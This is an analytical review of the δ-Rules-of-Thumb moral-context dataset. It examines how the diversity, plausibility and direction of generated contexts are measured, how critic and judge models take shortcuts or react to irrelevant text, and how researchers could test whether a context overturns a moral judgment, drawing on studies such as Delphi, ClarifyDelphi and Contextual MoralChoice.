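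N = (M + 1)(C + 1) / (R + 1) − 1.

Bhagavatula and colleagues drew two random samples, each containing 30% of the dataset. They counted a statement in the second sample as a recapture if its wording closely matched a statement about the same concept in the first, with a cut-off of 0.85 on BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1. By this estimate, I2D2's dataset had at least three times as many distinct statements per concept as GenericsKB, a collection of general statements from existing texts.

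The method can overestimate the number of distinct statements when a dataset contains many copies. If two samples of 300 are drawn from 1,000 different statements, about 90 should appear in both, and the formula gives about 995. If the 1,000 statements are all copies of one sentence, every statement in the second sample counts as a recapture, and the formula gives 300 instead of 1. Removing repeats within each sample first would correct this. For δ-Rules-of-Thumb, statements would also have to be matched across actions, and by meaning instead of wording.

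*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining pairs. Under this definition, the barbecue with friends would probably count as a repeat.

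Many leading models of the time gave fewer than three different answers in ten attempts. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74. These figures aren't comparable with the final student's 5.69, because the prompts differed and the student's figure counts elaborations as distinct. But they suggest that a larger student wouldn't necessarily write more varied contexts.

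A third approach compares *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. When two texts have much the same content, the similarity of their embeddings is close to 1. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

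Answers to the same request can have similarity scores this high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, compared answers that addressed the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, the share above 0.8 was two to three times as high, so some excess repetition remains. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. An embedding filter would likewise score different moral contexts as similar, because every context for setting a fire is about a fire. The entailment filter is at least more precise, since it tests whether one context implies another.

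Embeddings also match human judgments of meaning only moderately. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches answers sentence by sentence. Whether models appear to be growing more alike also depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that the embedding distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. But Qiu and colleagues compared models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures and found that, on most of the measures that changed, each model had become more repetitive while different models had grown further apart. Using several current models as teachers might therefore add variety to the wording and details of contexts, though perhaps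 less to the underlying ideas.

The most relevant measure of diversity for moral contexts is how many different considerations they raise. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Many of the situations in Social-Chem-101 came from the same kind of forum. The study sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common values made up 82% of models' mentions but only 35% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of models' mentions and under 6% of people's.

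Russo and colleagues summarise variety with *entropy*,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of mentions that go to value i. Entropy is zero if every explanation cites the same value and highest if all values are equally common. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. The same calculation on the rationales in δ-Rules-of-Thumb would show whether its many topics rest on a few values.

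Models can produce a wider range of considerations when asked for a list. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked 11 models to list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should consider, and compared the lists with those of professional philosophers. In 100 cases, considerations that only the models raised outnumbered those that only the philosophers raised by 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar merged items with an embedding similarity above 0.70. Because that cut-off can merge different points or separate identical ones, they also had GPT-5.4 read the full lists, and counted only the considerations that both methods found on one side alone.

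The student in δ-Rules-of-Thumb generates each of its ten contexts independently, and the filter then deletes repeats. Zhang and colleagues found that models produced more varied answers when they were given their earlier ones and had to write something different. Training a student to generate its contexts in sequence, with the earlier ones as input, might reduce repetition before filtering, including the elaborations that the entailment filter lets through.

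## Trivial, implausible and backward contexts

A bad context can pass both the critic and the repetition filter. Rao and colleagues examined errors in the final student's output and describe three kinds, here called trivial, implausible and backward.

A *trivial* context adds a detail that could matter for other actions but makes no difference to the one being judged. For "staying up all night", the student model generated "while in a relationship". An *implausible* context is impossible, very unlikely or unnatural. For "participating in a chess team", the model generated a context in which the team consists of people convicted of serious crimes. A *backward* context has the opposite of the requested effect. When the prompt asked for a context that makes "offering people money" less acceptable, the model generated one in which the money goes to someone in a vulnerable financial situation,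 which most people would say makes the action more acceptable.

The paper doesn't report how often these errors occur. People rejected 29% of the final student's most likely contexts, but that figure doesn't separate trivial contexts from backward ones. The published dataset probably contains trivial contexts too. One of its entries makes "touching your friend's butt" less acceptable "while they are in the middle of a private conversation", though the conversation isn't the main problem with the act.

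### No label for plausibility

Crowdworkers produced the critic's training data by filling in a form that covered only a context's moral effect and its rationale. Trivial and backward contexts counted as invalid, so the critic learned to reject them.

The form had no question about whether the context was likely. A team of serious criminals does make joining more questionable, so a careful rater could accept the context, and the critic would then learn from it as a good example. When people later evaluated the students and the dataset, they also rated the language, but only for fluency and grammar, and the sentence about the chess team would easily pass on both. They approved the language of 99.8% of the released contexts they checked.

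The 85.9% of released contexts rated valid may include far-fetched ones that have the right moral effect. Unless raters rejected those without being asked to, the share of contexts that are both valid and plausible is lower.

Language models tend to write about likely things, which offers some protection against implausible contexts. But the model is prompted for contexts with a moral effect, and the critic selects for those whose effect is clear. An extreme situation often has a clearer effect than an everyday complication, such as a chess team that practises on the evening you promised to your children. Raising the threshold to 0.96 may have made implausible contexts more common, though no one has checked.

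How much plausibility matters depends on what the contexts are for. Philosophers use bizarre cases to test moral principles, and a bizarre context can serve that purpose. But if the aim is to work out what a bare description leaves open, likelihood matters a great deal. Let J(a, c) be the acceptability of action a in context c. One way to think of the acceptability of the bare action is as an average over the circumstances in which people do it:

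J(a) = Σ_c P(c | a) · J(a, c).

If one chess team in 10,000 consists of serious criminals, and this lowers the acceptability of joining by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average acceptability falls by 0.00005. If one team in ten practises on an evening promised to the children, and this lowers acceptability by only 0.1, the average falls by 0.01, or 200 times as much. The critic's ratings reflect the direction of the effect but not P(c | a), the probability of the context given the action. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) likewise aims for questions with consequential answers, which can be unlikely.

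### Contexts that seem good or bad whatever the action

Some contexts are morally good or bad in themselves. In one published entry, "engaging in bullshit" becomes more acceptable "in order to protect a vulnerable person from harm". The same purpose would help to excuse lying, trespassing or missing a dinner. The context is valid, but it reveals little about bullshit in particular.

The critic could also learn a shortcut from such contexts, associating "protect" and "harm" with "more ethical" and largely ignoring the action. Rao and colleagues report that vulnerability is an important weakening context in the dataset. For example, taking advantage of people is worse if they are vulnerable. The student may have produced the backward context about offering money by applying this pattern to an action that vulnerability makes more ethical.

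Rudinger and colleagues tested for this kind of shortcut in δ-NLI. In addition to the classifier that was given both the norm and the context, they trained one to predict the direction from the context alone.

| Input | Accuracy on social norms |
|---|---|
| None (always the more common label) | 51.6% |
| Context alone | 71.6% |
| Norm and context | 86.2% |

The classifier that never saw the norm beat always guessing the more common label by 20 points, which is 58% of the full classifier's 34.6-point gain. Rudinger and colleagues attribute this to *annotation artifacts*, habits of wording that give away the label. Part of the gain may also reflect how morality works. An emergency does excuse many things, for example, and a classifier that has learned this isn't relying on an artifact.

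The label might be even easier to predict from the context alone in δ-Rules-of-Thumb. In δ-NLI, saving a child's life undermines the norm against killing an animal but supports a norm in favour of first aid, so the label depends on the norm. In δ-Rules-of-Thumb, saving the child makes both actions more acceptable, so the label is the same. No one is known to have run the test on this dataset.

Some evidence suggests that models rely on stock contexts when asked to change the moral judgment of an action. In *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write contexts in which an otherwise harmless action would be wrong. Funerals and hospitals came up so often that the researchers limited how many such contexts they kept. A funeral is an easy answer because it makes many otherwise harmless actions wrong.

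The critic's task differs slightly from the δ-NLI test because the critic receives the requested direction and judges whether the context achieves it. A corresponding test would train a second critic on the direction and the context without the action. If its accuracy were close to the original critic's, and well above what always answering "valid" would achieve, the original critic might not be using the action in many of its judgments. Training the second critic would take no more compute than training the first.

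A high score would be only a warning. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 300 examples that simple models could already solve, most likely through artifacts, from the part of δ-NLI based on image captions. They kept the added sentence and rewrote the claim so that the right answer changed. For example, blackout curtains over the windows weaken the claim that a concert is at night but strengthen the claim that it is during the day. A model that used only the added sentence would give the same answer both times.

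The full model got about 75% of the rewritten examples right without any training on them, while a simple classifier based on words and short phrases got 24% right. So a model can learn from data full of shortcuts and still use the rest of the input most of the time. But the quarter it got wrong would matter if the model were used as a filter, especially if the student learned to write more of the contexts it misjudges.

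A low partial-input score would not rule out shortcuts in the critic either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes shortcuts that need a little of both inputs. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a classifier that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding one word from the first sentence raised its accuracy to 74.6%. A critic could similarly learn that "friend" in the action and "abusive" in the context make a valid pair, without working out who abused whom.

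Researchers could test the critic more directly by attaching each context to a randomly chosen action and measuring how far the critic's score falls. "While in a relationship" should score well with some actions but badly with staying up all night. Some contexts would remain valid after the swap, so people would have to rate a sample of the new pairs for comparison.

### Adding to an action or replacing it

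A context should add circumstances without changing the action. Adding "at a barbecue" to "setting a fire" makes the action more acceptable, and someone is still setting a fire. But if a model makes "stealing a bike" more acceptable by writing that the owner gave the bike to the person taking it, the action is no longer stealing. A rater might call this context valid because the new situation is more acceptable, but it gives no reason why stealing could ever be excusable.

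A useful test is whether the original description is still true once the context is added. In one published entry, someone buys lottery tickets to support a charity. They are still buying lottery tickets, so the purpose is a genuine circumstance of the action, even if people who approve are mostly approving of the donation. Setting a fire in a fireplace also passes, because it is a more specific way of setting a fire. A context fails if it reveals that a supposed theft was a gift, because then nothing was stolen.

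Rudinger and colleagues tried to prevent such replacements from being written. They required a real-world situation and prohibited denying or repeating the norm, which ruled out the answers that took the least effort. The prompt for GPT-3 in δ-Rules-of-Thumb has no comparable rule. A sentence requiring that the action still takes place would have made each request only slightly longer.

The model behind the repetition filter could also check whether each context contradicts the action, since models trained to recognise entailment usually learn to recognise contradiction as well. This would probably catch the context in which the bike was a gift. Subtler replacements, such as a "lie" that both people know is a joke, would be harder to catch.

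Another approach is to settle what the action is before looking at contexts. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, collected 300 scenarios about six actions that involve killing, deceiving or breaking the law. A language model standardised the descriptions, and a second step grouped those that described the same action. A program then sorted the scenarios for each action into contexts, according to how 101 people had judged them ("blame", "neutral" or "support"). This keeps a difference between two actions from being mistaken for a difference between two contexts, but the study covered only six actions, far fewer than 115,000.

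### Nine categories in δ-NLI

δ-NLI offers the frequencies that are missing for δ-Rules-of-Thumb, although for older models and a slightly different task. Rudinger and colleagues took 25 contexts for social norms from each of two models, GPT2-XL and BART, and sorted them into nine categories. One category is for good contexts and the other eight are for errors.

| Category | GPT2-XL | BART |
|---|---|---|
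| Good | 56% | 32% |
| Has no effect on the norm | 8% | 24% |
| Undermines the norm instead of supporting it | 8% | 8% |
| Supports the norm instead of undermining it | 8% | 24% |
| Restates the premise | 4% | 0% |
| Restates the norm | 0% | 4% |
| Contradicts the premise | 4% | 0% |
| The premise or norm is itself nonsensical | 0% | 0% |
| The context is nonsensical, or another error | 12% | 8% |

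Each context accounts for four percentage points, so small differences mean little. The table also lists two of GPT2-XL's contexts as restating or contradicting a premise, although social norms in δ-NLI have no premise. The paper's combined figures for both models are 4% for the category of nonsensical norms and 6% for the last category, but the separate figures imply 0% and 10%.

Backward contexts were at least as common as ineffective ones, making up 16% of GPT2-XL's contexts and 32% of BART's. For example, one model generated the context that you are trying to save a child's life to support the norm that it is wrong to kill an animal. Restatements were rare, perhaps because the models were trained on contexts by people who weren't allowed to write any. The student in δ-Rules-of-Thumb had no such human-written examples to learn from.

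As in δ-Rules-of-Thumb, contexts that make sense but are far-fetched had no separate category. The last category covers a different problem, as when one model, given the norm that you should be respectful of people who just had a baby, wrote that the baby is your first child. This turns the person who should be respectful into the parent.

The models also wrote the same sentence as both a supporting and an undermining context. Rudinger and colleagues compared each model's five supporting contexts for a norm with its five undermining ones, and found at least one sentence in both lists for 97.5% of the norms with BART and 33.9% with GPT-2. A context can't both strengthen and weaken a norm overall, so each repeated sentence has at least one wrong label.

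Some errors in δ-Rules-of-Thumb could be found without human ratings. The repetition filter never compares strengthening contexts with weakening ones, so the same context could appear under both labels for one action. Each action has an average of 2.3 strengthening and 2.7 weakening contexts, which leaves only about 700,000 opposing pairs to compare. If the two contexts in a pair entail each other, at least one label is wrong. The number of errors found this way would be a minimum, because the check would miss backward contexts that have no counterpart under the opposite label.

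### Judges that react to irrelevant text

Someone building such a dataset in 2026 might replace the critic with a large language model. The model would judge the action with and without the context, and the filter would keep the context if the judgment shifted in the requested direction. This works only if irrelevant text doesn't change the model's judgment.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short, irrelevant stories before moral questions. One pleasant story describes a quiet Saturday breakfast, a neutral one describes brushing out an elaborate hairdo, and an unpleasant one describes a drunk stranger grabbing your sleeve at a station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from a duty.

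In one test, the models chose between two actions, one clearly better than the other, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The table shows the average probability of choosing the action that follows the moral rule.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
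| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The shift of about 30 points that Shaw and colleagues highlight occurred only in Llama. The neutral stories alone produced more than two thirds of that shift, so Llama was mostly reacting to the presence of extra text. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, moved by about one point.

Another test is closer to δ-Rules-of-Thumb because the models judged whether short everyday actions are wrong. After an unpleasant story, Qwen3-4B's average probability of answering "wrong" rose from 11.9% to 33.1%. GPT-4.1's rose from 29.0% to 32.8%, but neutral stories raised it more, to 35.5%. The stories were about 16 times as long as the questions, so a context of a dozen words would probably have less influence.

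A filter built on a small model could therefore accept trivial contexts, especially gloomy ones when the request is for a weakening context. One remedy is to measure how far neutral text of the same length shifts the judgment and subtract that shift. For Llama in the first test, this would reduce the effect of the unpleasant stories from 29.7 points to 9.2.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to those circumstances. Letting them reason first reduced this sensitivity but did not eliminate it. In one case, Qwen3-4B reasoned that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and used this to predict what the user would do. A filter should therefore prompt models to judge whether an action is acceptable rather than to predict what someone would do.

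van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested smaller changes to longer texts. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them in several ways. Some rewrites changed one trivial detail, for example by setting a conversation about an inheritance at breakfast. Others added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the weather. Four other models then decided who was at fault.

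| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| One trivial detail | 6.9% |
| One irrelevant sentence added | 8.1% |
| One inessential sentence removed | 7.9% |
| Told from another point of view | 24.3% |

The models also gave inconsistent verdicts across three runs on 8.3% of the original posts, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of the small changes as noise. This comparison understates the effect, because each rewrite received only one verdict, which the researchers compared with the majority of the three runs. If the inconsistent runs were split between two verdicts, a fourth run on the unchanged posts would differ from the majority in only about 3% to 5.5% of cases, which is one to two thirds of 8.3%. Trivial details therefore seem to have had a small effect.

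Even if trivial contexts change verdicts only through random noise, they can pass a filter that keeps every context that changes a verdict. If 7% of them do so, a student that writes many trivial contexts will get some into the training data. Asking for each verdict several times and requiring the same change each time would remove most contexts that pass by chance, but not those that pass because of a stable bias.

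The wording and layout of the instructions mattered more than trivial details. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts changed. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. The critic in δ-Rules-of-Thumb has an advantage here, because its input always has the same format and it always gives the same score to the same input.

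It also learned from thousands of contexts that people had marked as ineffective or backward, so irrelevant details may mislead it less often than they would a general model of its size. Researchers could easily test this by attaching "on an unusually warm day" to a few thousand actions for which the weather doesn't matter, scoring each one in both directions, and counting every context that passed as an error.

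### Checking for naturalness

None of these tests would catch the chess team, because its moral effect is real. Catching it requires asking separately whether the situation is natural. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, two reviewers asked this about 100 of Gemini's rewrites. They also checked whether the moral conflict was intact, whether Gemini had made the intended change, and whether it had changed anything else.

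Both reviewers found the conflict intact in all 100 cases, and 94 rewrites passed overall with both. One reviewer judged 99 texts coherent and natural, and the other 95. The problems they mention include awkwardly placed sentences and details that don't fit the story. Asking about moral effect would not reveal these problems.

The check for unintended changes was less successful. One reviewer found them in 19 rewrites and the other in 8. They agreed on 75 of the 100 cases, but in only one of those did both see an unintended change. A vague question such as "Has anything else changed?" can produce labels too inconsistent to train a critic on, because it leaves more to the reader's judgment than a specific question such as "Could this happen to someone who joins a chess team?"

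Han and colleagues had ChatGPT write actions and contexts, then had it filter out actions that would be impossible in their context, such as following traffic rules while running in a park. A second filter removed actions that weren't wrong in their context. The researchers then matched the contexts with photographs, and up to five people judged whether each action was wrong, okay or impossible in the situation shown.

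People agreed unanimously on 934 situations. They judged the action impossible in 397 of them, okay in 350 and wrong in 187. So only 20% had the intended moral effect, and 43% were judged impossible even though the first filter was supposed to remove such cases. Some of these failures may come from photographs that didn't match the written context, and current models would probably filter better than the ChatGPT of 2023. Still, the researchers discovered the problem only because people could answer "impossible". If the only choices had been "wrong" and "okay", the same people would have had to judge the morality of actions that couldn't take place.

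A third question on the critic's form could have asked how likely someone doing the action would be to find themselves in the situation described. Answers for the same 20,000 contexts would have been enough to train a second critic for plausibility. Using it as a strict filter would risk removing emergencies, which are also rare but are among the best reasons for breaking a rule. Publishing the plausibility score with each context instead would let researchers leave out the chess team when studying everyday conduct and keep it when testing moral principles.

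## Measuring whether a context overturns a judgment

The people who rated contexts for δ-Rules-of-Thumb judged whether a context had the requested effect and, in the later evaluations, whether that effect was significant or slight. They did not judge whether the action was acceptable, so it is unknown how many of the 578,000 contexts overturn a judgment.

Rao and colleagues avoided absolute verdicts to leave room for different moral views. Comparisons are also easier to agree on. Two people who disagree about whether white lies are wrong may both accept that lying to a patient about a diagnosis is worse. But the form gives the same rating to a context that makes a kind act criminal and to one that makes a kind act much kinder.

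### What the defeasibility score contains

The defeasibility score combines two kinds of context, and the published figures are enough to separate them. Let s be the share of contexts that shift the judgment significantly and l the share that shift it slightly. Then

validity = s + l and score = s + l/2,

which gives

s = 2 · score − validity and l = 2 · (validity − score).

For the final student, s is 2 × 0.56 − 0.71 = 0.41. The table uses the same calculation for the other models. Rao and colleagues published the split between significant and slight shifts for the released dataset, so its score is derived from that split. Rounding could change the derived shares by up to two points.

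| Writer | Human validity | Score | Significant shift | Slight shift | Significant, as a share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 18% | 38% | 32% |
| Student trained without the critic | 0.51 | 0.39 | 27% | 24% | 53% |
| Base student | 0.54 | 0.42 | 30% | 24% | 56% |
| Student after round 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Student after round 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 38% | 24% | 61% |
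| Final student | 0.71 | 0.56 | 41% | 30% | 58% |
| Released dataset | 0.86 | 0.77 | 68% | 18% | 79.5% |

The final student writes more than twice as many significant contexts as GPT-3. Much of that difference already existed in the student trained on contexts the critic hadn't filtered, so filtering can't fully explain it. Perhaps a small model writes blunter contexts, such as ones about drunk drivers, but nobody has checked. After round 1, the score rose because more contexts were valid, while the share of valid contexts that were significant stayed at about 60%.

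That share is 79.5% in the released dataset. The critic learned only to predict whether a context was valid, but the threshold of 0.96 seems to have selected for large effects too, presumably because they are easier to recognise.

Even a significant shift may not overturn a judgment. Only a weakening context can overturn the judgment of an accepted action, and only a strengthening one can overturn the judgment of a condemned action. If strengthening and weakening contexts occur in the same proportions for accepted and condemned actions, between 46% and 54% of the contexts in the dataset shift the judgment in a direction that could overturn it. Counting only significant shifts leaves about 177,000 to 219,000 contexts, or 31% to 38% of the dataset. The number that do overturn a judgment could be far smaller, although slight shifts would add some for borderline actions.

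### A model that gives verdicts

To find out whether a context overturns a judgment, someone has to judge the action both with and without it. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, presented Delphi, a model that can do this automatically by predicting how people would judge a short description. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong. The label changes to okay if the bear is killed to save a child, but not if it is killed to please a child.

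Delphi was trained on a collection of 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, mostly in the United States. About 1.5 million of these came from Social-Chem-101, the source of the actions in δ-Rules-of-Thumb, so Delphi's training data probably includes verdicts on many of the same actions. Its predictions matched people's labels for 92.8% of new examples from the full collection, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 with no examples in its prompt.

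An action is harder to judge in an unfamiliar context. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) wrote 259 situations that add contexts of varying complexity to simple actions. When a context changed people's judgment, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match.

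That would be a perfect result for the labels in δ-Rules-of-Thumb, which record only the direction of a shift. Whether a context overturns a judgment also depends on the size of the shift, which Delphi got wrong about a quarter of the time. An error in size doesn't always produce the wrong verdict, but it easily can for borderline actions.

### Rewarding questions that pull verdicts apart

*ClarifyDelphi* uses Delphi's verdicts to train a model that writes questions about missing circumstances. For the situation "offering someone a cup of coffee", the model might write "Who did you offer it to?" A second model generates one answer that strengthens the usual judgment (a colleague) and one that weakens it (a toddler). A third combines each answer with the situation into a natural phrase. Delphi then assigns each phrase probabilities for "bad", "ok" and "good", and the reward for the question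 increases with the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained the answer-generating model mainly on the human-written contexts in δ-NLI. They had GPT-3 write a question that each context could answer. For the context "Your child is in danger", the question was "What are you protecting your child from?" This produced about 80,000 examples. For 53% of the situations, at least one question had both an answer that strengthened the judgment and one that weakened it. For example, the norm that your kids should be your number one priority is stronger if they are toddlers and weaker if they are adults.

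The reward is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If P and Q are Delphi's probabilities after the two answers, and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(j) log₂(P(j)/M(j)) + ½ Σ Q(j) log₂(Q(j)/M(j)),

where j runs over "bad", "ok" and "good". With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The probabilities in this example are invented:

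| Question about offering coffee | First answer: bad, ok, good | Second answer: bad, ok, good | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | a colleague: 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | a toddler: 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Why did you offer it? | they had been up all night: 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | you had made too much: 0.05, 0.75, 0.20 | 0.40 |
| When did you offer it? | in the morning: 0.05, 0.35, 0.60 | in the evening: 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.01 |

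The reward correctly ranks "who" above "when". But "why" also earns a high reward, although offering the coffee is acceptable after either answer. The formula ignores the order of the three classes, so a move from "ok" to "good" counts as much as an equal move from "ok" to "bad". The reward can also be low when a context overturns a judgment. If one answer gives 0.45 for "bad" and 0.50 for "ok", and the other gives 0.55 and 0.40, the verdict changes from "ok" to "bad" but the reward is below 0.01. Merging "ok" and "good" before computing the reward would solve the first problem. Solving the second requires a separate count of verdicts that change to or from "bad".

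Before the reward is calculated, an entailment model removes answers that the situation entails or contradicts. These answers either add no information, such as that the coffee was a drink, or describe a different situation, such as that the stolen bike was a gift. δ-Rules-of-Thumb does not include this check.

The question writer first learned from about 33,000 questions written by crowdworkers. Pyatkin and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 6,000 steps, with a penalty for straying too far from its initial behaviour. The training took about two days on four graphics cards and used a version of Delphi with 770 million parameters. The version with 92.8% accuracy has 11 billion parameters.

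### When Delphi changes its verdict and people don't

Pyatkin and colleagues compared the trained question writer with a method that used the reward more directly. In that method, a model wrote a question for each of 14 opening words, such as "what", "who" or "did", and a program picked the question whose answers moved Delphi's probabilities furthest apart.

In the human test of the questions, raters first judged whether each of 500 situations was generally okay. They then said whether they could think of an answer to the question about it that would change their mind, and of one that would make them more certain. Questions that at least two raters found irrelevant or uninformative had already been removed.

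| Method | Answers that change Delphi's verdict | People can imagine an answer that changes their mind | People can imagine a confirming answer | People can imagine both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained question writer | 25% | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Highest reward out of 14 | 33% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Always asking "why" | 22% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Question writer before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

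Choosing the highest-reward question out of 14 changed Delphi's verdict most often, but people found the trained generator's questions more useful. They even slightly preferred a simple "why" question to the highest-reward one. Selecting by Delphi's score also favors questions that Delphi misjudges, as can happen with any learned judge. The generator was trained on the same reward, but the penalty kept its questions close to the kind people ask.

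The forced opening words may also have hurt the direct method, since a good question about coffee rarely starts with "had". Delphi also judged answers that a model had generated, while people imagined their own, so a good question with badly written answers would do well with people and poorly with Delphi. The comparison is still a reason not to use Delphi alone to count overturned judgments in δ-Rules-of-Thumb, because the method that changed Delphi's verdict most often was not the one that people rated highest.

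The rate of 25% should be compared with an expected maximum of 50%, because each question gets one strengthening and one weakening answer, and normally only the weakening one should overturn the verdict. But Pyatkin and colleagues don't specify whether a change from "good" to "ok" counts. If it does, some of the changed verdicts don't cross the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

For every method, people found it easier to imagine an answer that confirmed their judgment than one that changed it. This fits the expectation that shifts are more common than reversals. However, the human ratings are a lenient measure, because a rater could answer "yes" based on a very unlikely circumstance. Showing raters a specific answer and asking them to judge again would have been a stricter test.

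### The same dilemma with one change

Contextual MoralChoice, Sauter and Schirmer's dataset, records a judgment before and after each context. Its dilemmas come from *MoralChoice*, which *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced. Sauter and Schirmer kept only dilemmas in which the original annotators agreed that exactly one of the two options breaks a given moral rule. They also neutralised some of these dilemmas, for instance by removing personal ties, so that the "before" version didn't already contain the context.

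In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The options are to kill the leader or to refuse. GPT-4o wrote three variations:

| Kind of context | Change to the dilemma | Variations in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 |
| Emotion | A recording contains the hostages' terrified screams | 138 |
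| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 178 |

GPT-4o was supposed to keep the outcomes fixed, but the first variation doesn't quite do this, because the original never mentions further crimes. Contexts about consequences may therefore have a larger effect partly because they add new benefits.

Sauter and Schirmer asked each of the 22 models about every version 60 times, using three phrasings, both orders of the options and ten repetitions. This averages out a model's preference for a particular wording or for the first option. If p(x) is the share of answers that choose to break the rule in dilemma x, and v(x) is the dilemma with the added context, the shift is

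p(v(x)) − p(x).

The context overturns the judgment if p(x) and p(v(x)) lie on opposite sides of one half. With 60 answers, a share near one half has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the share for a borderline dilemma can cross one half by chance.

The typical shifts of 5 to 15 points are averages, so they do not show how many judgments changed sides. An average shift of ten points could mean that every judgment moved by ten points, or that one in ten reversed completely and the rest did not change.

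Small shifts overturn only judgments that start near an even split, so Sauter and Schirmer also report how many dilemmas start there. On average, 14% of dilemmas lie between 40% and 60% for open models and 6% for closed ones. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 have few borderline dilemmas but often reverse their choice in response to emotional descriptions or stated consequences, so some of their shifts must be much larger than average. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm that a ban would prevent switched all of some models' answers from one option to the other, while people shifted only moderately.

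Reversals were also less common than smaller changes in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which models rated sets of similar claims, some reasonable and some not, with and without added emotion. With emotion added, the gap between the reasonable and unreasonable claims narrowed in 18% to 58% of the sets, depending on the model and the emotion. The unreasonable claims were rated above the reasonable ones in only 3% to 20%. Random variation in the ratings would also narrow some gaps, so the 18% to 58% range probably overstates the effect of emotion.

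### People and models respond to different contexts

The human survey used 20 of the dilemmas, and each participant saw only one version of each. The table compares the participants' average shifts with those of the models on the 108 dilemmas that have all three variations. The model averages are calculated from the published figures for each company.

| Kind of context | Average shift, models | Average shift, people | 95% interval, people |
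|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 10 points | 8 points | 4 to 13 |
| Emotion | 6 points | 11 points | 4 to 18 |
| Relationship | 5 points | 12 points | 5 to 19 |

People responded most when the dilemma involved someone close to them, while models responded most to stated consequences. The ranking of these factors for people is uncertain because the intervals overlap almost entirely. The instructions also told participants to follow their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family over calculation. The contrast with the models is more convincing for relationships, where the models' average is near the bottom of the human interval.

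Before any context was added, an average of 57% of people chose to break the rule, while the median was below one half for 19 of the 22 models. In many cases the majority of people already accept the action, so a context that favours breaking the rule can't overturn the majority's judgment. Such a context can often overturn a model's judgment, even if the shift is smaller. Comparing only the number of overturned judgments would therefore make the models look more sensitive to context than they are.

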